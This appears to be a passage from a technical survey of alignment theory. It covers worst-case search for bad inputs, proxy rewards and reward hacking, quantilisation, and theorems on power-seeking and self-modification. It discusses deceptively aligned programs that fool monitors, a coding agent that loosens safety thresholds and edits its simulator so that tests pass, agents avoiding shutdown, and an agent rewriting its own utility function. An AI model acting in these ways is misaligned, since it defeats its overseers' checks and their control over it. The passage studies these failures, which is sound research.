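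The designer could alternate between the two searches. After Opt finds a bad input, the designer adds it to a list of inputs that the next policy must handle, then asks for a new policy and tests it. Every call in this loop follows the rules. But each new policy may fail on an input that isn't yet on the list, and in the worst case the loop runs for exponentially many rounds.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved a version of this gap for neural networks that sort inputs into categories. Their networks use only addition, multiplication by constants and an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Deciding whether some small change to an input alters the network's answer is NP-complete. Deciding whether some setting of the network's parameters prevents this, even around a single input, is complete for the second level of the polynomial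 hierarchy. Even a machine that solved every NP problem instantly could not settle the second question efficiently, unless the hierarchy collapses.

The proof is a worst-case result, because it relies on networks built to compute logical formulas, which may not arise in practice. Marro and Lombardi suspect that the gap matters in practice too, because attackers have repeatedly broken new defences. They also found that a defence can avoid the gap by waiting until an input arrives and then searching for a successful attack near it. This search is NP-hard, but Opt could do it in one call. Ordinary methods did well at it on small image-recognition networks, where a pool of seven attack methods overestimated the distance to the nearest successful attack by only 2.04 to 4.65 per cent on average, though none of the methods was guaranteed to find that attack.

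Wei Dai applied the same classification to alignment research itself and compared it with the design of ciphers.

| Question about AI | Question about ciphers | Class | How cryptographers handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this design have a flaw? | Does this cipher have a flaw? | NP | Individual researchers find flaws. |
| Is this design free of flaws? | Is this cipher secure? | Complement of NP | Many people try to break it and fail. |
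| Is there an aligned design? | Is there a fast cipher with no flaw? | Second level | Governments sponsor contests for the whole field. |
| Is aligned AI impossible? | Is every cipher above a given speed insecure? | Complement of the second level | They leave it unsolved. |

On this analysis, aligned AI could be impossible even if no short argument proves it. Christiano replied that when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument that explains why. He also doubted that NP problems are easier in practice than second-level ones, since both classes contain problems that nobody can solve without exploiting special structure. Wei Dai granted that this might be true of the computation, but pointed out that people also have to convince one another that they have an answer.

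### Whether anyone could write the test

Searching for bad inputs is useful only if the overseer has a program that recognises bad behaviour. A commenter named Ofer doubted that anyone could write one. He worried that a program returned by Opt might contain an optimiser with goals of its own. Such a program might be deceptively aligned, behaving well while people can check it so that it can pursue its own goals later. Ofer argued that the program's behaviour on an input would then depend on whether the overseer could test that input.

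Christiano didn't see this as a problem. If the program behaves badly on any input, the search will find it, and if the prospect of being caught makes the program behave well on every input, the overseer has what they wanted. He added that an overseer who can't judge behaviour on a particular input already lacks a way to score good behaviour.

Ofer then asked who would do the judging. Opt can't use the judgement of human researchers who assess one case at a time, because it needs a program to maximise, and he wasn't confident that anyone could write the test as a program. Christiano said he hoped to get the program mostly from Opt, either with another call or by changing the original call so that it returns useful additional functions along with the policy.

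Christiano's first reply is sound if the test is accurate on every input. Ofer's last question is harder to answer, because using Opt to produce a test requires another U, which must score an accurate test above one that a deceptive program can fool. The exchange ended with a hope that such a test can be found, but without a method for finding it.

Ofer had mentioned that the problem might be avoided if the smallest or fastest program for a task never contains an optimiser with its own goals. Christiano had raised this possibility in *Open question* (2018). A program that works out whether it should predict well does unnecessary work, and a smaller one could just assume that it should. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that choosing the smallest or fastest program wouldn't always help. For a sufficiently varied set of tasks, that program may be one that learns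 a policy for each task, and a policy it learns could be deceptive. One commenter objected that a program with good rules for each task already built in might be faster than one that has to learn them.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a plan that faces the same obstacle, though it doesn't use the box. The plan starts with a "catastrophe detector", perhaps a group of AI systems that carefully investigate a model's outputs. One optimiser looks for inputs that trigger the detector while another trains the model to avoid triggering it. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, which is close to Ofer's worry.

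The plan's other weakness comes from not having Opt. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, estimating that probability takes about 10¹⁸ random samples. ARC hopes to do better by using the structure of the network. If the detector fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, ARC could estimate the three probabilities with about 3 million samples in total and multiply them. If finding such structure takes as long as training the model, the total computation would double, which would still meet Christiano's constant-factor standard.

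ARC also wants a way to tell when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, nobody has yet stated this goal as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Limited computation is a separate obstacle. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a defender with unlimited computation can detect some hidden faults that no efficient defender can.

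### When the box costs as much as brute force

Christiano also considers a version of Opt that needs 2ⁿ evaluations. People could actually build the two-call AI with this version, but it would be terrible because it would search through programs by brute force. An aligned AI would then have to match a very slow competitor.

The slower Opt changes which overheads matter, because each extra bit now doubles the number of evaluations and the longest policy accounts for most of the total. If the policies in an amplification sequence grow by just one bit per round, the total is 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ⁻¹ + … < 2 × 2ⁿ evaluations. A long sequence of rounds added too much computation with the fast Opt, but now takes less than twice as many evaluations as a single call for the longest policy. If Christiano's π⁺ needs ten more bits than a 100-bit π, finding it takes 10 per cent more computation than finding π with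 the fast Opt, and 1,024 times as much with the slower one. Searching for bad inputs is feasible as long as the inputs are no longer than the policy, but with inputs 20 bits longer, the search would take about a million times as much computation as finding the policy.

Christiano expected the slow benchmark to be easier to match. He agreed with Wei Dai that this is because designers no longer have to treat the search as a black box, which gives them more ways to compete with it. For example, they could keep a list of the best policies the search has tried and test the second-best if the best has a bad input. They would still need a program that recognises bad behaviour.

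Christiano thought even this version was far from trivial, and said that failing to match it would make him relatively pessimistic about aligning machine learning. Wei Dai asked why he wouldn't then conclude that it was impossible. Christiano answered that machine learning's long sequence of small steps might help. But a single step is so similar to generating several options and picking the best that he would be surprised if people could align local search but not that simpler process.

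## Theorems about agents that maximise a flawed reward

An agent with a box like Opt would find the highest-scoring policy even if the score were a poor measure of what its designers want. Several theorems describe what happens when an agent pursues a flawed reward. Some apply only to the policy with the highest proxy reward, so their conclusions can fail if the agent's search misses that policy. Others compare every pair of policies, so they hold however well the agent searches, but they don't show how much harm to expect.

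### Proxies that never reverse a preference

With J₁ as the expected true reward and J₂ as the expected proxy reward, Skalse and colleagues' condition for a hackable proxy is that the policy set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is unhackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the proxy score while lowering the true score. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to two policies whose true scores differ.

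Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for any search that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, and they make no assumptions about the path the search takes. They chose a strict definition because reinforcement learning is unpredictable. It often settles on mediocre policies, but sometimes improves suddenly and behaves in new ways.

In their three-room house, the owner values each clean room at one point. If the robot either cleans or skips each room, without choosing at random, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The values of the rooms matter too. A proxy that awards one point per clean room is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. It becomes hackable if the last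 room is worth 3, because it still ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning that one, although together they are worth only 2.5.

The attic-and-bedroom proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can make decisions at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic has a higher expected true reward than one that cleans only the attic (1.5 versus 1), but a lower expected proxy reward (0.5 versus 1).

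Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their theorem covers any policy set that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from its own. If the true reward distinguishes between any policies in such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank the policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all the same. A designer who could write a proxy that ranks them correctly would already know the correct ranking, and a proxy that scores them all the same gives the agent no guidance.

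*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a more general, geometric proof. It compares the direction of change in a policy's probabilities that raises the true reward fastest with the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If these directions differ at any policy, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change form a hackable pair. In the cleaning example, raising the kitchen's probability by 0.02 and lowering the attic's by 0.01 raises the true reward by 0.01 and lowers the proxy by 0.01. If the directions agree throughout an open set, the two rankings agree everywhere.

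The problem remains even when bad policies are excluded. The theorem also applies to the set of policies that score within any fixed margin of the maximum, however small, and to the set of policies that almost always take the same action in a given state.

If the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues' second theorem guarantees that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, adds a condition missing from the original statement, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less.

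The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. By the end every strict preference has reversed, so each must have passed through a tie. The reward at the first tie is the proxy, because it gives at least two policies equal value and hasn't reversed any pair. This works only if the first tie doesn't make every policy equal. It fails, for example, if the robot can only ignore the kitchen, clean it half the time or always clean it. The visit counts of these three policies lie on a line, so any reward must rank them by how often they clean, rank them in the opposite order or tie all three. No interesting unhackable proxy exists for this set.

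Even where an unhackable proxy exists, it may not be very useful. If a proxy is unhackable on a finite set of policies, at least one of the policies that are best under the true reward also has the highest proxy score, but other policies may share that score. For example, a robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic and bedroom can leave the kitchen dirty and still get the highest score. The theorem also doesn't show the designer how to find such a proxy without already knowing the true reward.

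### Why a smaller policy set is only a stand-in

A theorist who shrinks the policy set does not fully represent the difficulty real agents have in finding policies. An agent with more computation may find a policy that its search had missed, but it can never choose one that the theorist removed from the set. The theorist also fixes the set without regard to the proxy, even though the proxy affects which policies a search finds, because partial credit leads the search towards some policies and not others.

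A finite policy set is a poor substitute for limited search. A digital computer stores each number with limited precision, so the set of policies it can store is finite. A neural network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem would apply to such a set if the visit counts met the extra condition, but the proxy it supplies might differ from the true reward by only a single tie.

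An example with three policies shows the difference. Policies A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3. An agent draws policies at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being C and is otherwise equally likely to be A or B. The chance of finding C in N draws is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ.

The proxy is hackable, because it ranks C above A, whereas the true reward ranks A above C. A theorem about the exact maximiser would predict a true reward of 0. Both results are correct, but after 100 draws the agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having found C, and it almost certainly keeps B, the best policy. On average, searching does better than choosing a policy at random up to about 288,000 draws and worse beyond that.

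Suppose B and C swap proxy rewards and frequencies. The flawed policy C is now easy to find and has a proxy reward of 2, while the intended policy B has the highest proxy reward, 3, but turns up once in a million draws. The exact maximiser chooses B, so an analysis at the optimum would not reveal any flaw in this proxy. However, an agent that makes 100 draws almost certainly chooses C.

| Draws | Chance of finding the rare policy | Expected true reward if C is rare | Expected true reward if B is rare |
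|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1.9998 | 0.0002 |
| 1 million | 0.63 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| 10 million | 0.99995 | 0.0001 | 1.9999 |

When search takes a lot of computation, it can therefore hide a flaw that the optimum would reveal, or cause a failure that wouldn't occur at the optimum. Skalse and colleagues list the case of a robot that earned a high learned reward without grasping an object, by placing itself between the object and a camera. This was probably easier to find than a real grasp. The numbers in the table depend on random drawing, and a training method that earned partial credit on the way to C could find it much sooner.

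Some guarantees hold however strong the agent's search is, because they cover every policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives one for agents that plan with a slightly wrong model of their environment. Suppose that, after any action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within 0.001 of the correct value, and that each step earns between 0 and 1 points. If the agent's discounting gives it an effective horizon of 10 steps, then no policy can beat another by more than 0.09 points in the model and lose to it by more than 0.09 points in the environment. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit rises to about 9 points.

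### A forerunner about neglected goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved an earlier theorem about agents that do reach the maximum. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The paper assumes "complete optimization", meaning that the proxy score eventually approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there isn't one. Under this assumption, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

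Their example is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero.

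Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large if an attribute omitted from the reward can fall far enough, provided that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Their result concerns the end of the optimisation process and doesn't cover how much computation an agent needs to get there. An agent that ran out of computation halfway would have reached the best possible state.

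### How much a safe proxy has to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses how much information about the true reward a designer must put into a proxy to make it safe to maximise. It covers "consequentialist" rewards, which depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent produced it. An outcome can be a whole history, such as everything a coding agent will ever see in its logs. The true reward r*(o) of an outcome o lies between −1 and 1.

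The designer fixes a proxy r̂ before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment completely, so for each policy π it knows ρ*(o | π), the probability of every outcome. It chooses the policy

π̂ = argmax Σ ρ*(o | π) r̂(o), over all policies π,

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The expected true reward of this policy is V̂. The agent is thus an exact maximiser with perfect knowledge, and the model puts no price on either.

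Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below a threshold V†, which lies between two baselines. The upper baseline, the "contemporary value" V₀, is the highest average true reward that a policy can get when it is chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over, useless but harmless. The lower baseline, the "primordial value" V̄, is the expected true reward from an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might make the world uninhabitable. The threshold must be at least V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the lower baseline.

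The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The mutual information on the left is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the best chance any policy has of producing it, averaged over possible environments. D measures in bits how different two biased coins are, one that lands heads with probability V† and one with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. D grows as the second probability approaches zero.

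A thought experiment shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Someone sorts all the outcomes at random into a million boxes, only one of which will turn out to be open. The agent finds the open box and takes the outcome with the highest proxy reward inside it. The designer doesn't know which box will be open, so the proxy must rank a good outcome first in most of the boxes, and each additional box requires more information. The argument assumes exact maximisation, since the agent always takes the top outcome in the open box. An agent that tried only a few ordinary policies might never reach a harmful outcome that the proxy ranks first.

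| Quantity | What the theorem maximises exactly | Possible effect of costly search |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the agent, V̂ | Expected proxy reward over all policies | The agent misses the policy that causes the catastrophe. |
| Primordial value, V̄ | Expected reward under an unrelated objective, over all policies | Pursuing an arbitrary goal does less damage. |
| Attainability, p | The chance of producing one chosen outcome | The agent fails to produce outcomes that some policy could produce. |
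| Contemporary value, V₀ | Expected true reward among policies chosen without information | Little changes if these policies are about equally good. |

The theorem also requires the rewards of different outcomes to be independent draws from one distribution, so that learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about any other. The range of results policies can bring about must also be independent of what the designer wants.

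The condition about the range of results depends on the agent having many policies to choose from. If there were only one policy, its expected reward under these conditions would be the average reward of an outcome, which is also the primordial value, so there would be no gap between the baselines. The gap exists because most policies lead to outcomes much like the present, which people have shaped to suit themselves, while a capable agent can also reach outcomes unlike anything people have chosen. If an agent searches only familiar policies, its range of results depends on human preferences, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

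Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the condition about rewards is unrealistic, because people can infer that similar outcomes have similar value. In their second theorem, the agent can generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes but not between them. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that this generalisation may not help much, because if the outcomes in a group are all attainable in the same environments, the group is no easier to attain than any one of them.

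Many natural groups don't have this property. For example, a robot can produce some arrangement of dust that counts as a clean floor in almost any house, even though it can hardly ever produce one exact arrangement. Since p refers to the most attainable group, the factor 1/p is about 1 if the agent can almost always reach at least one group.

The bound depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and the most attainable outcome has a chance of one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger amounts, saying that a full description of one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which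 is far fewer than a full description takes if safe outcomes are common. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point.

In their example of a catastrophe, which doesn't rely on such numbers, a coding agent runs software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could add a rule against either trick after noticing it, but could not list all such tricks in advance. Random changes to the code would be unlikely to cause a blackout, because even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill.

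Marklund and colleagues conclude that almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. In the theorem, "sufficiently capable" means able to maximise the objective exactly in a known environment. The theorem doesn't give a lower level of capability at which the danger begins.

### Limiting the pressure on the proxy

The same model also has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the agent for moving away from P₀, a uniform distribution over the best policies that one could choose without information. The limited agent picks policy π with probability proportional to

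P₀(π) × e^(λf(π)),

where f(π) is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the "optimisation pressure". When λ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy. As λ grows, it more and more often picks the highest-scoring policies to which P₀ gives any probability.

For any positive number of bits, some proxy containing at most that much information and some value of λ give the agent an expected true reward above V₀. This requires only that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true reward once the environment is known. The proof builds a proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding independent noise to every outcome, then shows that increasing λ slightly from zero raises the expected true reward.

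Marklund and colleagues describe this as a way to get valuable outcomes, but the theorem guarantees only some, possibly tiny, improvement over V₀. It also doesn't guarantee that a designer's existing proxy has a good value of λ. The general pattern is plausible, since Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rises and then collapses as the proxy keeps improving.

The limit applies to how far the agent moves from P₀, not how much it computes. The agent still finds the exact best trade-off between proxy reward and the penalty, and calculating its probabilities directly would mean scoring every policy in the set. It could instead draw policies from P₀ and accept each with a probability that rises with its proxy reward. If the proxy rewards span a range R and the agent knows the highest of them, this takes at most e^(λR) draws on average, or about 100 when λR is 4.6.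 Light pressure therefore needs little search. The converse doesn't hold, because a robot that reads the maintenance code in a manual can move far from its usual behaviour without searching.

All of these results about maximisation assume that the proxy stays fixed. Both Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and Marklund and colleagues suggest letting people revise it as they learn how the agent behaves. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repeatedly train a policy on the current proxy, ask for preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's, and learn a correction to add to the proxy. Their algorithm treats the trained policy as optimal for the current proxy. If the search falls short of the optimum, a rare flaw may stay hidden throughout the repairs. With 100 draws per round, policy C would appear in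 about one round in ten thousand, so people would probably never get to object to it.

### Quantilisation

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that deliberately limits its search. The designer chooses a fraction q and a base distribution over policies, such as a model of what people would do. The agent ranks the policies by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, as measured by the base distribution. If q is 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what the base distribution would produce. Setting q to 1 reproduces the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, the agent approaches an exact maximiser over the policies that the base distribution can produce.

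A policy in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other policy gets probability zero. (If the cut-off falls within a group of tied policies, the agent takes only part of their probability.) So for any measure of harm c(π) that is never negative,

expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or how the proxy might fail. If actions drawn from the base distribution cause a catastrophe one time in a million, and the designer will accept a risk of one in a thousand, q can be as low as 0.001.

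A quantiliser is also easy to approximate. If the agent knows the score that marks the top fraction q, it can draw policies from the base distribution until one reaches that score, which takes about 1/q draws on average. Alternatively, it can draw 1/q policies and keep the best. This only approximates a quantiliser, but it satisfies the same bound, because the chance that a policy appears among n draws is at most n times its base probability.

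In the first version of the three-policy example, with q = 0.01, the quantiliser picks C with probability 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 0.0001 and otherwise picks B. The probability of picking C matches the chance of finding it in 100 draws, but giving the quantiliser Opt or a faster computer wouldn't change that probability, provided that it still followed the rule. An agent that stays safe only because it can't make more than 100 draws loses that protection once it can make more.

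The guarantee depends on a safe base distribution. In the reversed example, C makes up half of the base distribution and B one millionth. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks C with probability 0.9999, whereas a single random draw from the base distribution would pick it with probability one half. The bound still holds, but it allows up to 50 times the harm that C causes, so it rules nothing out. A uniform distribution over all possible plans would also weaken the guarantee, because useful plans would be so rare that q would have to be extremely small, making the factor 1/q extremely large.

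The same calculation limits the benefits of quantilisation, because it applies to good policies as well as bad ones. Suppose a cure for a disease appears in the base distribution once in a billion draws, and safety requires q to be at least 0.001. The quantiliser would then find the cure with probability at most one in a million. Quantilisation works best when the base distribution contains good policies fairly often and seriously harmful ones very rarely.

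Designers must also decide whether q applies to a whole policy or to each action. If an agent quantilises ten successive actions separately with q = 0.1, the bound allows a harmful sequence to become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilising the whole sequence once with q = 0.1 limits the increase to a factor of ten, but the agent must then draw and score complete sequences.

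## Theorems about power-seeking and self-modification

Theorists have also studied what agents would do under almost any reward, flawed or not. Some theorems show that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Another shows that an optimal agent with suitable values can safely have the option to rewrite its own program. If the agent's search is limited, the shutdown result partly holds, but the rewriting result fails.

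### Two doors

Power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals might all seek it. This idea is called instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) develops a formal theory of it using Markov decision processes, which here are models with a finite number of states, each with its own reward, in which the agent always knows its current state.

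Suppose such an agent has to choose between two doors. Door 1 leads only to shutdown, which the agent can never leave. Door 2 leads to three other outcomes, and the agent can settle permanently in any of them. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the outcome it settles in matters. If the four outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in some order, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown is worth 4 points in six of them, so an optimal agent takes door 1 in those six and door 2 in the other 18, or three-quarters of the cases.

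The agent also has more power behind door 2. Turner and colleagues define power in a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 behind door 1 and 3/4 behind door 2, because the highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average.

Their main theorem extends this kind of counting to other environments. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run behaviours, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, meaning that swapping certain states in pairs turns D′ into part of D. Suppose also that neither set shares states with any behaviour outside D and D′ that could be best for some reward function. Then an agent that maximises average reward will prefer D to D′ for most reward functions. In the example, swapping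 shutdown with any outcome behind door 2 gives the required copy.

"Most" here means that, for any reward function, if we list every version made by shuffling its rewards among the states, at least as many versions favour D as favour D′. The result is a count of reward functions, not the probability that a developer will choose one of them. A developer who wants the agent to accept shutdown can assign 4 points to shutdown, and an optimal agent will then take door 1. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

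Optimal agents don't always seek power, even in this statistical sense. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because the more powerful state is usually a detour. Their results for agents that value early rewards more than late ones hold only under stricter symmetries, which few environments have.

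### Retargetability

Real agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure chooses an outcome based on a target, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if one fixed shuffle turns every target that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B.

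A stronger version of the condition uses n different shuffles. Each target that favours A then has n partners that favour B, and no two targets share a partner, so at least n times as many targets favour B as favour A. In the two-door example, one can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the three other outcomes, so n is 3. At least three-quarters of the targets that favour one door over the other therefore favour door 2.

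This argument doesn't require the agent to find the best outcome. Suppose an agent draws outcomes at random, possibly drawing the same one twice, and chooses the best one it has drawn. Averaged over the 24 assignments, it is equally likely to choose each of the four outcomes, so it also takes door 2 three times in four. Drawing more outcomes changes which rewards lead it through door 2, but not the average.

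| Agent | Takes door 2 if the best outcome is behind door 1 | Takes door 2 if the best outcome is behind door 2 | Average over all 24 assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws one outcome | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Draws two outcomes | 56% | 81% | 75% |
| Draws ten outcomes | 6% | 98% | 75% |
| Optimal | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Inspects only the outcome behind door 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. This includes agents that accept anything above a threshold, quantilisers whose base distribution is uniform over outcomes, and even agents that look for the worst outcome. A different base distribution can remove the tendency. For example, if the base distribution gives shutdown a probability of 97% and each other outcome 1%, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 takes door 2 at most 6%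 of the time, whatever the rewards.

### Limits that remove or reverse the tendency

The agent in the table's last row has only enough compute to inspect the nearby outcome behind door 1, and it chooses only among outcomes it has inspected. No shuffle of the rewards sends it through door 2, so it isn't retargetable. The agent that draws one outcome at random does the same amount of searching but takes door 2 three times in four. Whether an agent limited to one inspection will tend to seek power therefore depends partly on which outcomes are easy for it to inspect.

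Drawing outcomes at random also assumes that the agent knows how to reach whichever outcome it draws. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination, and compare choosing actions at random to turning the steering wheel at random. If an outcome requires ten particular actions in a row, with five actions available at each step, an agent acting at random will produce that sequence about once in 9.8 million attempts. Such an agent would rarely reach outcomes that need long plans, however many there were.

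Limited search can even reverse the tendency. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with two outcomes on the left and three on the right. Two of the outcomes on the right each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number, so a learning agent will almost certainly never find them. For random rewards, an optimal agent goes right three times in five. The learning agent finds only three outcomes, two of them on the left, so it goes left two times in three.

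The same example led them to reconsider their definition of power. Under some policy, you would buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second definition, which uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the optimal one. By this definition, the learning agent has more power on the left. With rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, both it and an optimal agent have power 2/3 on the left, but on the right the learning agent has 1/2 and the optimal agent has 3/4.

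Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, couldn't train an agent to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards for items could make its agents leave. But if an algorithm that explores several rooms trains an agent to stay in the first room for a key, swapping the rewards for the key and a sword in another room will make the agent leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that records how to return to places it has found, can probably explore the whole level, so Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable.

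In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli attributed the safety of existing agents to their inability to learn the complicated behaviour needed to resist shutdown, so they expected power-seeking to become more common as training methods improved. They also conjectured that a procedure that approaches optimal behaviour over time will show the same tendency to seek power after some finite time. The conjecture doesn't specify how long this takes, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular agent has searched enough to be dangerous.

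### Which rewards to count

Retargetability removes the need to assume that agents are optimal, but it doesn't show which goals training will produce. As Turner argued about graders, an agent trained with a reward may not want that reward. Turner and Tadepalli's results apply to a trained agent's goals only if changing the reward still changes what the agent pursues. They think this is likely for very capable agents, but call it speculation.

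*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to connect the theorems to training more directly. Training rewards constrain an agent's behaviour only in the situations that come up in training, so many reward functions fit the same training rewards. Suppose the agent later faces a new choice between shutdown and a state it can keep returning to. Swapping the rewards of these two states leaves all the training rewards unchanged. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, the swap can turn a preference for shutdown into a preference for avoiding it, because the agent can collect the other state's reward repeatedly but the reward for shutdown only once.

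This partly answers the objection that designers don't choose rewards at random, since the shuffled rewards are ones the designers never tested. But to predict how a particular agent will behave, we still need a reason to think that training is about as likely to produce the swapped reward function as the original. If a training method reliably led agents to accept shutdown in new situations, the two would not be equally likely.

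Other critics doubt how much instrumental convergence predicts, even when it is true. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that the idea has some truth, but argues that results based on strong assumptions about goals or environments give it only limited support. An agent may also have to choose between options that no suitable definition of power can rank, such as one that brings more money and another that brings more allies. According to the paper, the idea should predict behavior better for agents with a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

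*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many of their goals from the claim that agents will pursue power. The second claim is much harder to establish, because an agent has several goals and may not sacrifice all the others for one. An argument that power-seeking leads to catastrophe must also show that agents would accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power.

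In the theorems, a single reward function already represents everything the agent values. If the agent cares about people, that function gives low rewards to outcomes in which people lose control. Turner and colleagues count this function and every shuffle of it, most of which attach the low rewards to unrelated outcomes. The objection is therefore about which reward functions real agents will have, and counting shuffles can't settle that.

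### Agents that can rewrite themselves

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a rational agent would protect its goals from change, because a future self with the same goals would be more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step, which can be its current policy or a different one.

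The result depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a command that replaces its utility function, which assigns a number to each situation, with one that always returns the maximum.

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | What it does about the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | It uses the bug, because its future self will rate everything as perfect. |
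| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming that its policy won't change | It is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, taking account of how its future self will act | It leaves the bug alone, because its future self would play worse chess. |

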